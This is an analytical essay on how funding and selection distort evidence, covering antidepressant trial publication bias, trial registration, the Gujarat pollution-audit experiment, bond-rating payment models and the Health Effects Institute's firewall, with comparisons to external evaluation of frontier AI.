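The same two steps affect the estimated size of the benefit. Effect size is the difference in average improvement between drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files. It was 0.37 for the trials with a published article, using the FDA's numbers, and 0.41 using the journals' numbers. Very roughly, 60% of the inflation came from missing trials and 40% from how articles reported the rest. Antidepressants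 looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's full set of trials, and the inflation ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

Reporting bias inflated the drugs' effect sizes in different ways. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 60% of the sertraline (Zoloft) trials had no published results, and the drug's effect size rose from 0.26 in the FDA's files to 0.42 in journals. All the fluoxetine (Prozac) trials had published results, but its effect size still rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29, which counting missing trials would not have revealed.

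Withholding results can mislead even if nobody runs a bad trial. Suppose a drug has a true effect size of 0.31 and a company tests it in many identical trials, each with 75 patients on the drug and 75 on placebo. That is close to the median size of the trials in the 2008 study. The results will vary by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{75}+\tfrac{1}{75}} \approx 0.16$$

A trial's result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the trial finds an effect of at least $1.96 \times 0.163 \approx 0.32$. Slightly fewer than half of the trials will reach that threshold, and their average result will be about 0.45. A journal that printed only these trials would exaggerate the drug's benefit by almost half, although every article in it would be correct. An AI developer that privately tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score exaggerates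 the model's performance in the same way.

When Turner and colleagues combined all the trials of each drug, every one of the 12 beat placebo, so the failed trials in the FDA's files don't show that the drugs are useless. But the journals' overestimate could lead researchers to run trials that are too small. Researchers who believed the journals' effect size of 0.41 would plan a new trial with about 94 patients per group, expecting an 80% chance of a significant result. If the true effect is 0.31, their chance is about 57%, and they would need about 164 patients per group for an 80% chance.

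In the worst case, the drug does nothing. Robert Rosenthal, one of the researchers on the 2008 study, described this possibility in 1979, when he coined the term "file drawer problem". He imagined journals filled with the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance when none exists, while the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*).

### Newer antidepressants

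*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files contained 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, journals published seven (47%) as negative. The 2022 paper gives the equivalent figure for the older drugs as 11% (4 of 37 trials), but the counts in the 2008 paper give 8% (3 of 36).

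For the newer drugs, the effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in journals. That gap of 0.05 is half the older gap of 0.10, but the newer drugs also had smaller effects, so the inflation fell less as a percentage of the FDA figure, from 32% to about 21%. It disappeared in a second analysis limited to doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, but that analysis favors doses that did well in trials, and companies have little reason to hide good results.

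All the remaining problems involved two of the four drugs, vilazodone and desvenlafaxine. Six negative trials were never published, five of them trials of vilazodone. Two negative trials of desvenlafaxine were published only in an article that pooled them and presented the combined result as positive. The planned analysis carried forward each dropout's last score, but the article's main analysis handled dropouts differently. Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned results and found an effect of 0.10, with an interval of −0.08 to 0.28, so pooling alone would not have made the effect significant. The article did report the separate, nonsignificant results, but not until the fifth page of its results section.

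Turner and colleagues list a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, all of which were published in a journal in some form. The other eight have no registry number, and six of them were never published. Journals accurately reported six of the eight negative trials with a registry number and one of the seven without.

This is consistent with registration discouraging companies from hiding trials, but the evidence is weak. Five of the six missing trials tested the same drug, so a single company's decision could account for most of the difference. The unregistered trials may also have been older, from a time when hiding results was more normal. Both pooled desvenlafaxine trials were in the registry, which suggests that registration makes a trial harder to hide but doesn't ensure that the article about it is fair.

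### Heart trials before and after registration

The main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Researchers who preregister a trial there publicly state its primary and secondary outcomes before the results are known. If they later emphasize a different outcome, readers can at least find out.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for a change around that date in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been entered in the registry before publication.

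Outcome switching could explain such a drop. If a treatment does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

Real outcomes are usually related, which lowers the figure, but researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the results still have a large advantage. In 12 of the 25 later trials, Kaplan and Irvin found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers could have presented those benefits as the main result, around half of the later trials could have looked successful, not far from the 57% among the earlier trials.

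Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the drop. Tougher comparators don't seem to explain it, since the share of trials using placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Journals' preference for positive results is also an unlikely cause, since researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Industry involvement doesn't explain the drop either, because companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and 21 of those 23 found no benefit. Trials with mixed funding can therefore regularly produce results that disappoint the company. The agency's control may have contributed to this, as it was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

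But that change in control is also a problem for the comparison, because it happened at about the same time as registration. Ordinary care for heart patients also improved around then, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The outcomes changed too, since ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery, and only four of the 25 later trials used such a measure as their primary outcome. Most of the rest counted events such as heart attacks and deaths, and preventing a death is harder than lowering someone's blood pressure.

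The timing of registration is another weakness. Kaplan and Irvin classed a trial as registered if it entered the registry before publication. But 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so many were probably under way before the registry opened. Researchers could still have chosen their outcome measures before seeing the results, but these trials don't test what happens when researchers commit to a plan before enrolling anyone.

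Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop from 57% to 8%. The drop is too large to dismiss as chance, but registration may be responsible for only a small part of it.

### Preregistration and the sponsorship effect

Oostrom has better evidence because she compares trials with and without the drug maker's involvement. If better ordinary care or a shortage of good new drugs made all trials less successful, that would affect both groups, and the gap between them would not need to change. But the gap shrank from 0.22 standard deviations in favor of trials with the maker's involvement, among those published up to 2005, to about 0.07 in later trials. This decline is statistically significant.

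Oostrom chose 2005 because leading medical journals began to require registration then. She also compared preregistered trials directly with the others. The sponsorship effect was 0.19 in trials that were not preregistered and almost exactly zero in those that were. This difference is less certain because it is significant only at the 10% level.

A change other than registration could also have produced these results if it affected only sponsored trials. Drug companies faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden antidepressant trials in the same years, and a new US law on reporting results followed in 2007. The preregistered trials in the sample also came about ten years later on average than the others, so the second comparison is partly another comparison of old and new trials. Oostrom says it is difficult to separate the effect of registration from the effects of these other changes.

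An effect of zero is also odd because so many results were missing. Oostrom looked up 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, and her data contained results for just 23% of them. If companies were still choosing which results to release, one would expect some of the sponsorship effect to remain. Companies may have become less selective about which trials they left out, or the estimate of zero may be imprecise. The evidence suggests that preregistration reduces the sponsorship effect, but doesn't show that it removes it.

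Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for signs of selection in the statistical strength of results from pre-approval drug trials. Without selection, results that just reach significance at the 5% level should be about as common as results that just miss it. Among trials that were not preregistered, they found a jump in the number of results that just reached significance. Researchers could produce such a jump by adjusting their analyses or by leaving out results that narrowly missed.

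### Registered Reports

Under ordinary preregistration, journals and researchers still decide whether to publish after the results are in. With a Registered Report, researchers submit their question and methods to a journal, which reviews the plan and accepts the paper before the research begins (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). A disappointing result then gives the journal no reason to reject the paper, and the researchers have much less reason to abandon it.

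*An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so ordinary papers almost certainly give a distorted picture. It is less clear how much of the gap the Registered Reports format explains, because researchers choose whether to use it. They may prefer it for risky ideas or for repeating earlier studies they doubt, and such studies would often fail to support their hypotheses under any format. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to compare Registered Reports with closely matched papers, and noted that there was relatively little earlier evidence on whether the format works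 as intended.

In psychology, papers with ordinary preregistration report positive results about as often as similar papers without it. This suggests that the journal's promise to publish in Registered Reports may do more than the public plan, although the two kinds of paper also differ in other ways. More than 300 journals offered or required Registered Reports by late 2021, but Turner and colleagues found that major medical journals had been slow to adopt them.

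### How registration fails in practice

Researchers can register a trial late. A plan filed after the data are in looks much like one filed in advance, so readers have to check the dates. Turner and colleagues note that many journals that officially require advance registration still publish a substantial number of trials registered late or not at all.

Researchers can also register a trial on time and then report different outcomes from the ones they registered. Journals are separate from the registry and can still accept or reject an article based on its results. The registered plan has an effect only if someone compares the article with it. The FDA's statisticians do this as part of their job and have the raw data they need, but a busy doctor is unlikely to check.

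Missing results are probably the most common failure. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of trials comply with the US reporting law, and her own figure of 23% suggests that many registered trials have little public record beyond the registry entry. This is still better than when unpublished trials stayed hidden, because readers can now see that a trial exists and ask what happened to it, but they can't include its results in an average.

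### What makes registration enforceable

Registration spread when ignoring it began to cost researchers something. Three kinds of pressure have mattered most.

| Source of pressure | What it requires | Cost of ignoring it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journals, from 2005 | Registration before the first patient enrolls | Member journals refuse the article | Journals apply the rule unevenly, and it can't force anyone to publish |
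| US law, from 2007 | Registration within 21 days of the first enrollment, and results within a year of completion | Fines | The government has rarely, if ever, collected them |
| FDA approval | Methods in advance, then all results and raw data | The company risks losing approval | The public may not see the files, and they omit many trials |

After the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in 2004 that its members would publish only registered trials, registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. The rule had this effect because researchers need publications and companies need articles to show to doctors. It puts much less pressure on a company that would rather not publish a trial.

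The 2007 law was supposed to deal with those trials, but enforcement has been weak. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, the law effectively came into force only for trials due after January 2018. The institute tracks compliance because the FDA does not do so publicly. Turner and colleagues point out that by 2022 the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines but had not. Oostrom wrote in 2024 that it had never imposed one. The FDA does send warnings. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that Duchesnay and Addex received letters in October 2026 for failing to report results.

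The FDA's files are the strongest of the three because a company that wants to sell a drug can't avoid them. They also made it possible to measure the bias, since Turner and colleagues needed a list of trials that did not depend on their results. AI evaluation has no comparable public record of the outside tests that developers commission.

But public access to the FDA's files is incomplete. For eight of the 12 older antidepressants, the 2008 study relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. The agency has since become more open. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) describes disclosure plans that cover the letters in which the FDA declines to approve a drug. Some lawyers object. In *Expert*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the attorney Eva Temkin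 argues that publishing such letters for unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations.

The FDA also has less power once it has approved a drug. It often requires further studies after approval, and Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of them behind schedule. The record for drugs may be better than this suggests. A paper in *JAMA Network Open*, which RAPS's *Study* summarizes, found that when makers took on such studies at the time of approval, they completed them for nearly nine in ten drugs and made most of the results public.

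## Pollution audits in Gujarat: changing who picks and pays the auditor

Trial registration makes it harder for a drug company to hide a bad result, but the company still chooses and pays the people who run the trial. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses and pays them comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized experiment with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

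### The old system

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring outside audits of polluting plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a funder of the experiment. Each plant had to hire and pay a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

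As safeguards, the court required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports and cut off water and electricity to plants that skipped the audit.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Prices were one sign of this. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying an average of 24,000. Some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

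To test the auditors' accuracy, the researchers sent engineering colleges to repeat the measurements without warning ("back-checks"). The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were at 75% to 100% of that limit, but only 19% of back-checks fell in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks.

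The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-checks did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had spent just enough on filters to comply, or if the government had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, which suggests that auditors often wrote down a safe-looking number without measuring anything. Some of the gap may not be false reporting, because plants knew when auditors were coming and may have cleaned up for the day. But that wouldn't explain why audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include.

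### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one.

| Part of the system | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price, 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
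| Checks on readings | The regulator gives reports little scrutiny | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, more accurate auditors earn more |

The researchers invited every certified audit firm to take part, and more firms wanted to join than the study needed. Each firm received plants in proportion to its number of audit teams. Plants had to use their assigned auditor, so they could not replace one who reported unfavorable results. The fixed fee came from money raised for the study and was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.

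The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, typically about ten days later. They did not compete with the auditors for work, because they were certified for a different class of plants. Auditors knew they had a 20% chance of a back-check, but in the first year the researchers announced no penalty for doing badly.

In the second year, pay depended on the average gap between an auditor's readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees per audit.

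### Effects on reports and pollution

False reports fell by about 80%. The table compares the two groups near the end of the second year, when the researchers also ran back-checks at plants in the old system.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
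| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the back-checks found. The improvement came from the same firms changing how they reported, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems over both years and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one.

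Plants in the new system also polluted less. When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28%. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system affect it a lot. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

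Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them.

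### Which part made the difference

The researchers introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately, so the result can't be credited to any single change. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for organizing audits of AI systems, cites the experiment as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid the auditors. Audits were more accurate under the whole package, but the effect of central payment alone is unknown.

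Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, before there were any bonuses, so random assignment, fixed pay and back-checks together had an effect. The bonuses probably added to it. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling during the first year, presumably because plants were cleaning up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. However, the researchers also recruited and assigned auditors afresh at that point, which could have contributed. There is weaker evidence that back-checks had an effect on their own. Auditors in the old system did not expect back-checks, but those whose clients had recently been back-checked reported more accurately.

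A small example with invented numbers shows why the parts depend on each other. Suppose an auditor finds that a plant is over the limit. Each audit brings a profit of 10,000 rupees, and the plant would hire the auditor for two more years in return for a clean report. Telling the truth therefore costs 20,000 rupees in future profit. If a back-check exposes a false report and the regulator decertifies the auditor, the auditor loses two years of profit from 15 plants, or 300,000 rupees. A false report pays when

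$$B > p \times q \times L$$

where $B$ is the future profit from pleasing the plant, $p$ is the chance that a back-check exposes the false report, $q$ is the chance that the regulator then acts, and $L$ is the loss from decertification.

Without back-checks, $p$ is zero, so lying has no expected cost. If $p$ is 20% and the regulator always acts, lying has an expected cost of $0.2 \times 1 \times 300{,}000 = 60{,}000$ rupees, so the auditor does better by telling the truth. But if the regulator acts on only one case in four, the expected cost falls to 15,000 rupees, and lying becomes profitable again.

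Back-checks may also fail if plants can still choose their auditors. Suppose that four other clients would leave an auditor with a reputation for strictness. Reporting truthfully would then cost the auditor $5 \times 20{,}000 = 100{,}000$ rupees, more than the 60,000 that lying would be expected to cost even with a regulator who always acts. Random assignment prevents this by reducing $B$ to zero, since plants can't choose or avoid an auditor.

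Random assignment alone isn't enough either, because the plant can still offer a bribe. Almost any bribe would be worth taking without back-checks, but if there are back-checks and the regulator always acts, a bribe would have to exceed 60,000 rupees to be worth taking. The fee also matters, because an auditor who is paid 24,000 rupees for 40,000 rupees' worth of work has a reason to skip the sampling, no matter who assigns the job. Bonuses help when the regulator is reluctant to punish anyone, because less accurate auditors automatically lose money.

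### What Gujarat kept

The regulator approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the court's permission, and they took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But according to 3ie, as of 2019 the regulator had not introduced on-site back-checks, and its officials reviewed the reports instead. No official gave a reason, though 3ie suggests a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been responsible. We can't infer from the experiment how well this version works, because it never tested random assignment and fixed fees without back-checks. In the example above, $p$ would be close to zero and a small bribe could be enough.

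Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar systems but did not adopt them, partly because they had no existing outside auditors to reform. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now require random assignment of environmental auditors and leave fees to later guidelines. But the rules also allow a project's owner to assign an audit, so companies can hire auditors to check their own compliance (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). The old conflict of interest could return if regulators come to rely on those auditors' reports.

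### Who pays for bond ratings

Bond ratings provide another test of whether the payer influences the result, though not a randomized one. When a company borrows by selling bonds, rating agencies grade how likely it is to repay, and a better grade usually means a lower interest rate. Agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but Moody's began charging the issuers (the companies selling the bonds) in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

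Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used the four-year gap between the two switches to compare the agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. As a result, issuers' interest rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

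Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in bonds can't explain why S&P caught up. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. This is good evidence that ratings became more generous when issuers paid, but a more generous rating can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors, possibly because issuers gave more information to an agency they were paying. If so, the ratings have the same problem as AI evaluations, where a developer's involvement can bring both influence and better information.

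Investors can also want inflated ratings, because some must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings and so benefit when a risky, high-yield bond gets a good grade. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones with three agencies paid by issuers and found no consistent advantage for either model. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Replacing one interested payer with another may therefore do little good. In Gujarat, the new payer had no obvious reason to want a clean report, and the back-checks would have exposed many false reports.

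After the 2008 financial crisis, U.S. Senator Al Franken proposed that a public body choose the credit rating agency for each new structured finance product, a security built from a pool of loans such as mortgages. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to introduce this system unless it found that an alternative would better serve the public interest and protect investors. In a December 2012 report, SEC staff asked for more research before any decision, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The law firm Orrick noted that the report recommended a roundtable discussion as the next step.

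The SEC appears never to have introduced central assignment. More than a decade after the law passed, Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, was still arguing against a proposal, favored by critics of the system, to bar issuers from choosing and paying raters. Lucas accepts that issuers shop around for high ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business, but doubts that removing this incentive would be enough to make ratings accurate.

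### Could AI evaluation copy Gujarat?

Random assignment requires several auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on external safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. These organizations also specialize, as SecureBio does in biological risks, so there might be only two or three suitable candidates for a biology evaluation.

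There are also few frontier developers, so an evaluator would probably work with the same ones again and might still want to stay on good terms with them. Frequent reassignment would also mean evaluators spend more time learning developers' internal systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

Back-checks work only if two teams can measure the same thing separately. AI evaluations partly meet this condition, because another team can rerun the same hacking tasks with the same tools and budget if the developer keeps a fixed version of the model available. But differences would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat. A second team may get a higher score because it is better at drawing out the model's abilities, even if the first team reported its results honestly. As with pollution readings, a single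 mismatch is weak evidence of bias, so a regulator would have to look for evaluators whose results are consistently too favorable.

Judgments about a whole company are even harder to back-check. No instrument measures whether a developer would notice its own AI agents misbehaving, and two careful evaluators could read the same evidence differently. Brundage and colleagues note that frontier AI auditing lacks universally accepted criteria detailed enough to settle such disagreements.

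The biggest gap is that no body has the power to assign evaluators to AI developers. Gujarat's regulator was backed by a court order and could shut down a plant that refused an audit. An AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could usually decline the evaluation or provide less access, even if a government institute ran the lottery.

Central payment would be easier to arrange. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by regulators and an industry-wide levy as possible sources, without recommending one. But central payment would reduce developers' influence less than it reduced factories' influence in Gujarat, because AI evaluators would still depend on the developer for access to the model. Pollution auditors could bring their own equipment and mainly needed to be let into the factory.

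Back-checks are probably the easiest part to copy, at least for tests of what a model can do. A developer could agree in advance to give a second team the same model and access to repeat a random fifth of the tests. That team could come from a government institute with its own computing power. Someone would still have to penalize evaluators whose results repeatedly failed the back-checks. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but that body would first have to set up an accreditation system.

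## The Health Effects Institute: industry money behind a firewall

In the Gujarat experiment, the auditors' fees came from money that researchers had raised for the study, but a central fund for AI evaluation would probably get much of its money from AI developers, who have a stake in the results. Two American research funders show how differently industry money can work. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) studies air pollution with money from vehicle makers, and the Center for Indoor Air Research studied indoor air with money from tobacco companies.

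### How the institute works

HEI is a nonprofit in Boston that grew out of a dispute between vehicle companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the US pollution regulator. From 1977, the Clean Air Act required the companies to test the health effects of their emissions. Greenbaum (2022), speaking as HEI's president in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, describes the research of the time as "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives wanted evidence that both sides could trust, and HEI opened in 1980.

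The EPA typically provides half of HEI's money and the industry provides the other half. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) counts 28 companies that were contributing at the time. The EPA awarded HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

The Health Effects Institute's sponsors have some say over who runs it, because the EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board. They have much less say over individual studies. The board appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors, whose employees can't serve on either. Studies are chosen through open competition. Outside specialists assess the applications, the Research Committee makes its selection, and the board does a final check. The Review Committee examines the finished work, so the scientists who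 picked a study don't also judge it.

Researchers may publish in journals, but they must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran. HEI publishes all of these reports, whatever the result, with a commentary from the Review Committee. This makes it hard to withhold a study or change its main outcome without disclosing it, as happened in antidepressant trials.

Sponsors can still influence which questions the Health Effects Institute studies. They may comment on drafts of its calls for applications, and the institute consults them, along with other interested parties, when it sets priorities. The firewall is therefore stronger for the choice of researchers, the analysis and publication than for the choice of questions.

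### The Six Cities reanalysis

In the 1990s, two large studies linked early death to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society study followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities and found a difference of 17% among the 50 cities that had data on fine particles. In 1997, the EPA relied partly on these studies to set new limits on fine particles.

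Critics argued that the researchers had not fully accounted for smoking and inactivity, and had measured pollution over too few years. If the critics were right, the case for the new limits would be weaker. Outsiders couldn't check these claims, because the researchers held the data and had promised the participants confidentiality. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists pressed the EPA to get the data released. Harvard and the American Cancer Society then asked HEI to organize an independent reanalysis and offered complete access to the data.

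HEI's board appointed a nine-member expert panel and excluded anyone who had worked on either study. The panel invited research teams to apply and received 13 applications from the United States, Canada and Europe. It checked the applicants for conflicts of interest on both sides of the dispute, such as having done research meant to promote a position on the new limits, worked closely with the original researchers, or helped write the EPA's scientific review. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

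HEI presented the team's plan for public comment in April 1998. An advisory board of experts from industry, government, universities and nongovernmental organizations commented on the plan and on early progress. But neither the EPA nor the companies reviewed the final report before HEI published it in 2000.

Krewski's team first repeated the original calculations. It found death rates 28% higher for the Six Cities Study and 18% higher for the American Cancer Society study, both close to the original figures. Auditors checked a sample of the original records and found a few errors, none of which materially changed the results. The team then tried many other models, adding factors such as physical activity, income and water hardness. The link between particles and deaths remained, an unwelcome result for companies whose engines emit particles.

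Some findings were more mixed. Neighboring cities tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so the 154 cities provide less evidence than 154 unrelated cities would. The link between pollution and death rates became weaker when the team allowed for this, and weaker again when it added sulfur dioxide to the model. Vehicle makers might have welcomed the sulfur dioxide finding, since coal-burning power plants emit far more of that gas than cars do. The reviewers warned that the adjustment for neighboring cities may have gone too far. If sponsors had influenced the report, they might have changed how much weight it gave such findings without changing the headline numbers.

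### How much one unwelcome result shows

The reanalysis shows that HEI could publish findings its industry sponsors didn't want, but it is much weaker evidence that the firewall was the reason.

Even a biased institute might have reported this result. The original researchers had the right to comment in the same report, and they had their own copies of the data, so a false failure to replicate would have been easy to expose. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the firewall works and that it doesn't. Suppose also that an institute with a working firewall would publish such a result 95% of the time, and one with a failed firewall 60% of the time. After seeing the result, the probability that the firewall works is

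$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 61\%$$

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the result should change our view only slightly. We would learn more from a result that a biased institute could easily have hidden.

The result also disappointed only half of HEI's funders. The EPA had just used both studies to justify its new limits, so a failed replication would have embarrassed it. Almost any clear answer would have pleased one sponsor and disappointed the other.

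The reanalysis may also be unrepresentative of HEI's work, because Greenbaum's talk uses it as an example and an institute is likely to choose examples that make it look independent. HEI published another result that the industry probably disliked. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reports that a longer analysis of the American Cancer Society study confirmed the risk and suggested that deaths from heart disease may be much higher than previously thought. But this was a follow-up of the same study, so it adds less than a result from new data would.

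A better test would compare HEI's nearly 400 studies and reviews with other funders' work on the same pollutants, much as Oostrom did for drugs.

### The tobacco industry's version

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, and outwardly it closely resembled HEI. Its stated mission was to sponsor "quality, objective research" on indoor air, including second-hand smoke, and it had a board of scientific advisers.

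The center funded some projects after scientists had reviewed the proposals, and others, called "special-reviewed" projects, that tobacco executives approved directly. *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) compared the two groups, and *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* (Bero) gives the main figures.

| | Peer-reviewed projects | Special-reviewed projects |
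|---|---|---|
| Who judged the proposals | Scientific advisers | Tobacco executives |
| Awards, 1989 to 1993 | $11,209,388 | $4,022,723 |
| Main subject | 70% examined pollutants other than tobacco smoke | Almost two-thirds concerned second-hand smoke |
| Supported the industry's position | Less often | More often |
| Used by the industry to oppose smoking restrictions | Less often | More often |

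The executives controlled only about a quarter of the money, but they spent it where the industry most needed evidence. Most of their projects measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its health effects. Bero thinks this may have helped the industry argue that exposure was too low to matter. Data from three special-reviewed projects appeared at government hearings on indoor air or on smoking in aircraft.

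Both streams had the same founders and operated in the same years, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of executive approval than comparing two separate organizations would. It still doesn't show that scientific review made the answers more honest. A study of another pollutant is unlikely to support the industry's position on smoke, so the difference in subject could explain much of the difference in support. Separating the effect of review from the effect of subject would require comparing only the projects on second-hand smoke.

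Barnes and Bero suggest that the peer-reviewed stream also helped the companies by giving the center credibility and drawing attention to other pollutants. In 1992, the center removed second-hand smoke from its mission statement. Even if reviewers judge each proposal fairly, a question can go unanswered if the funder has steered the program away from it.

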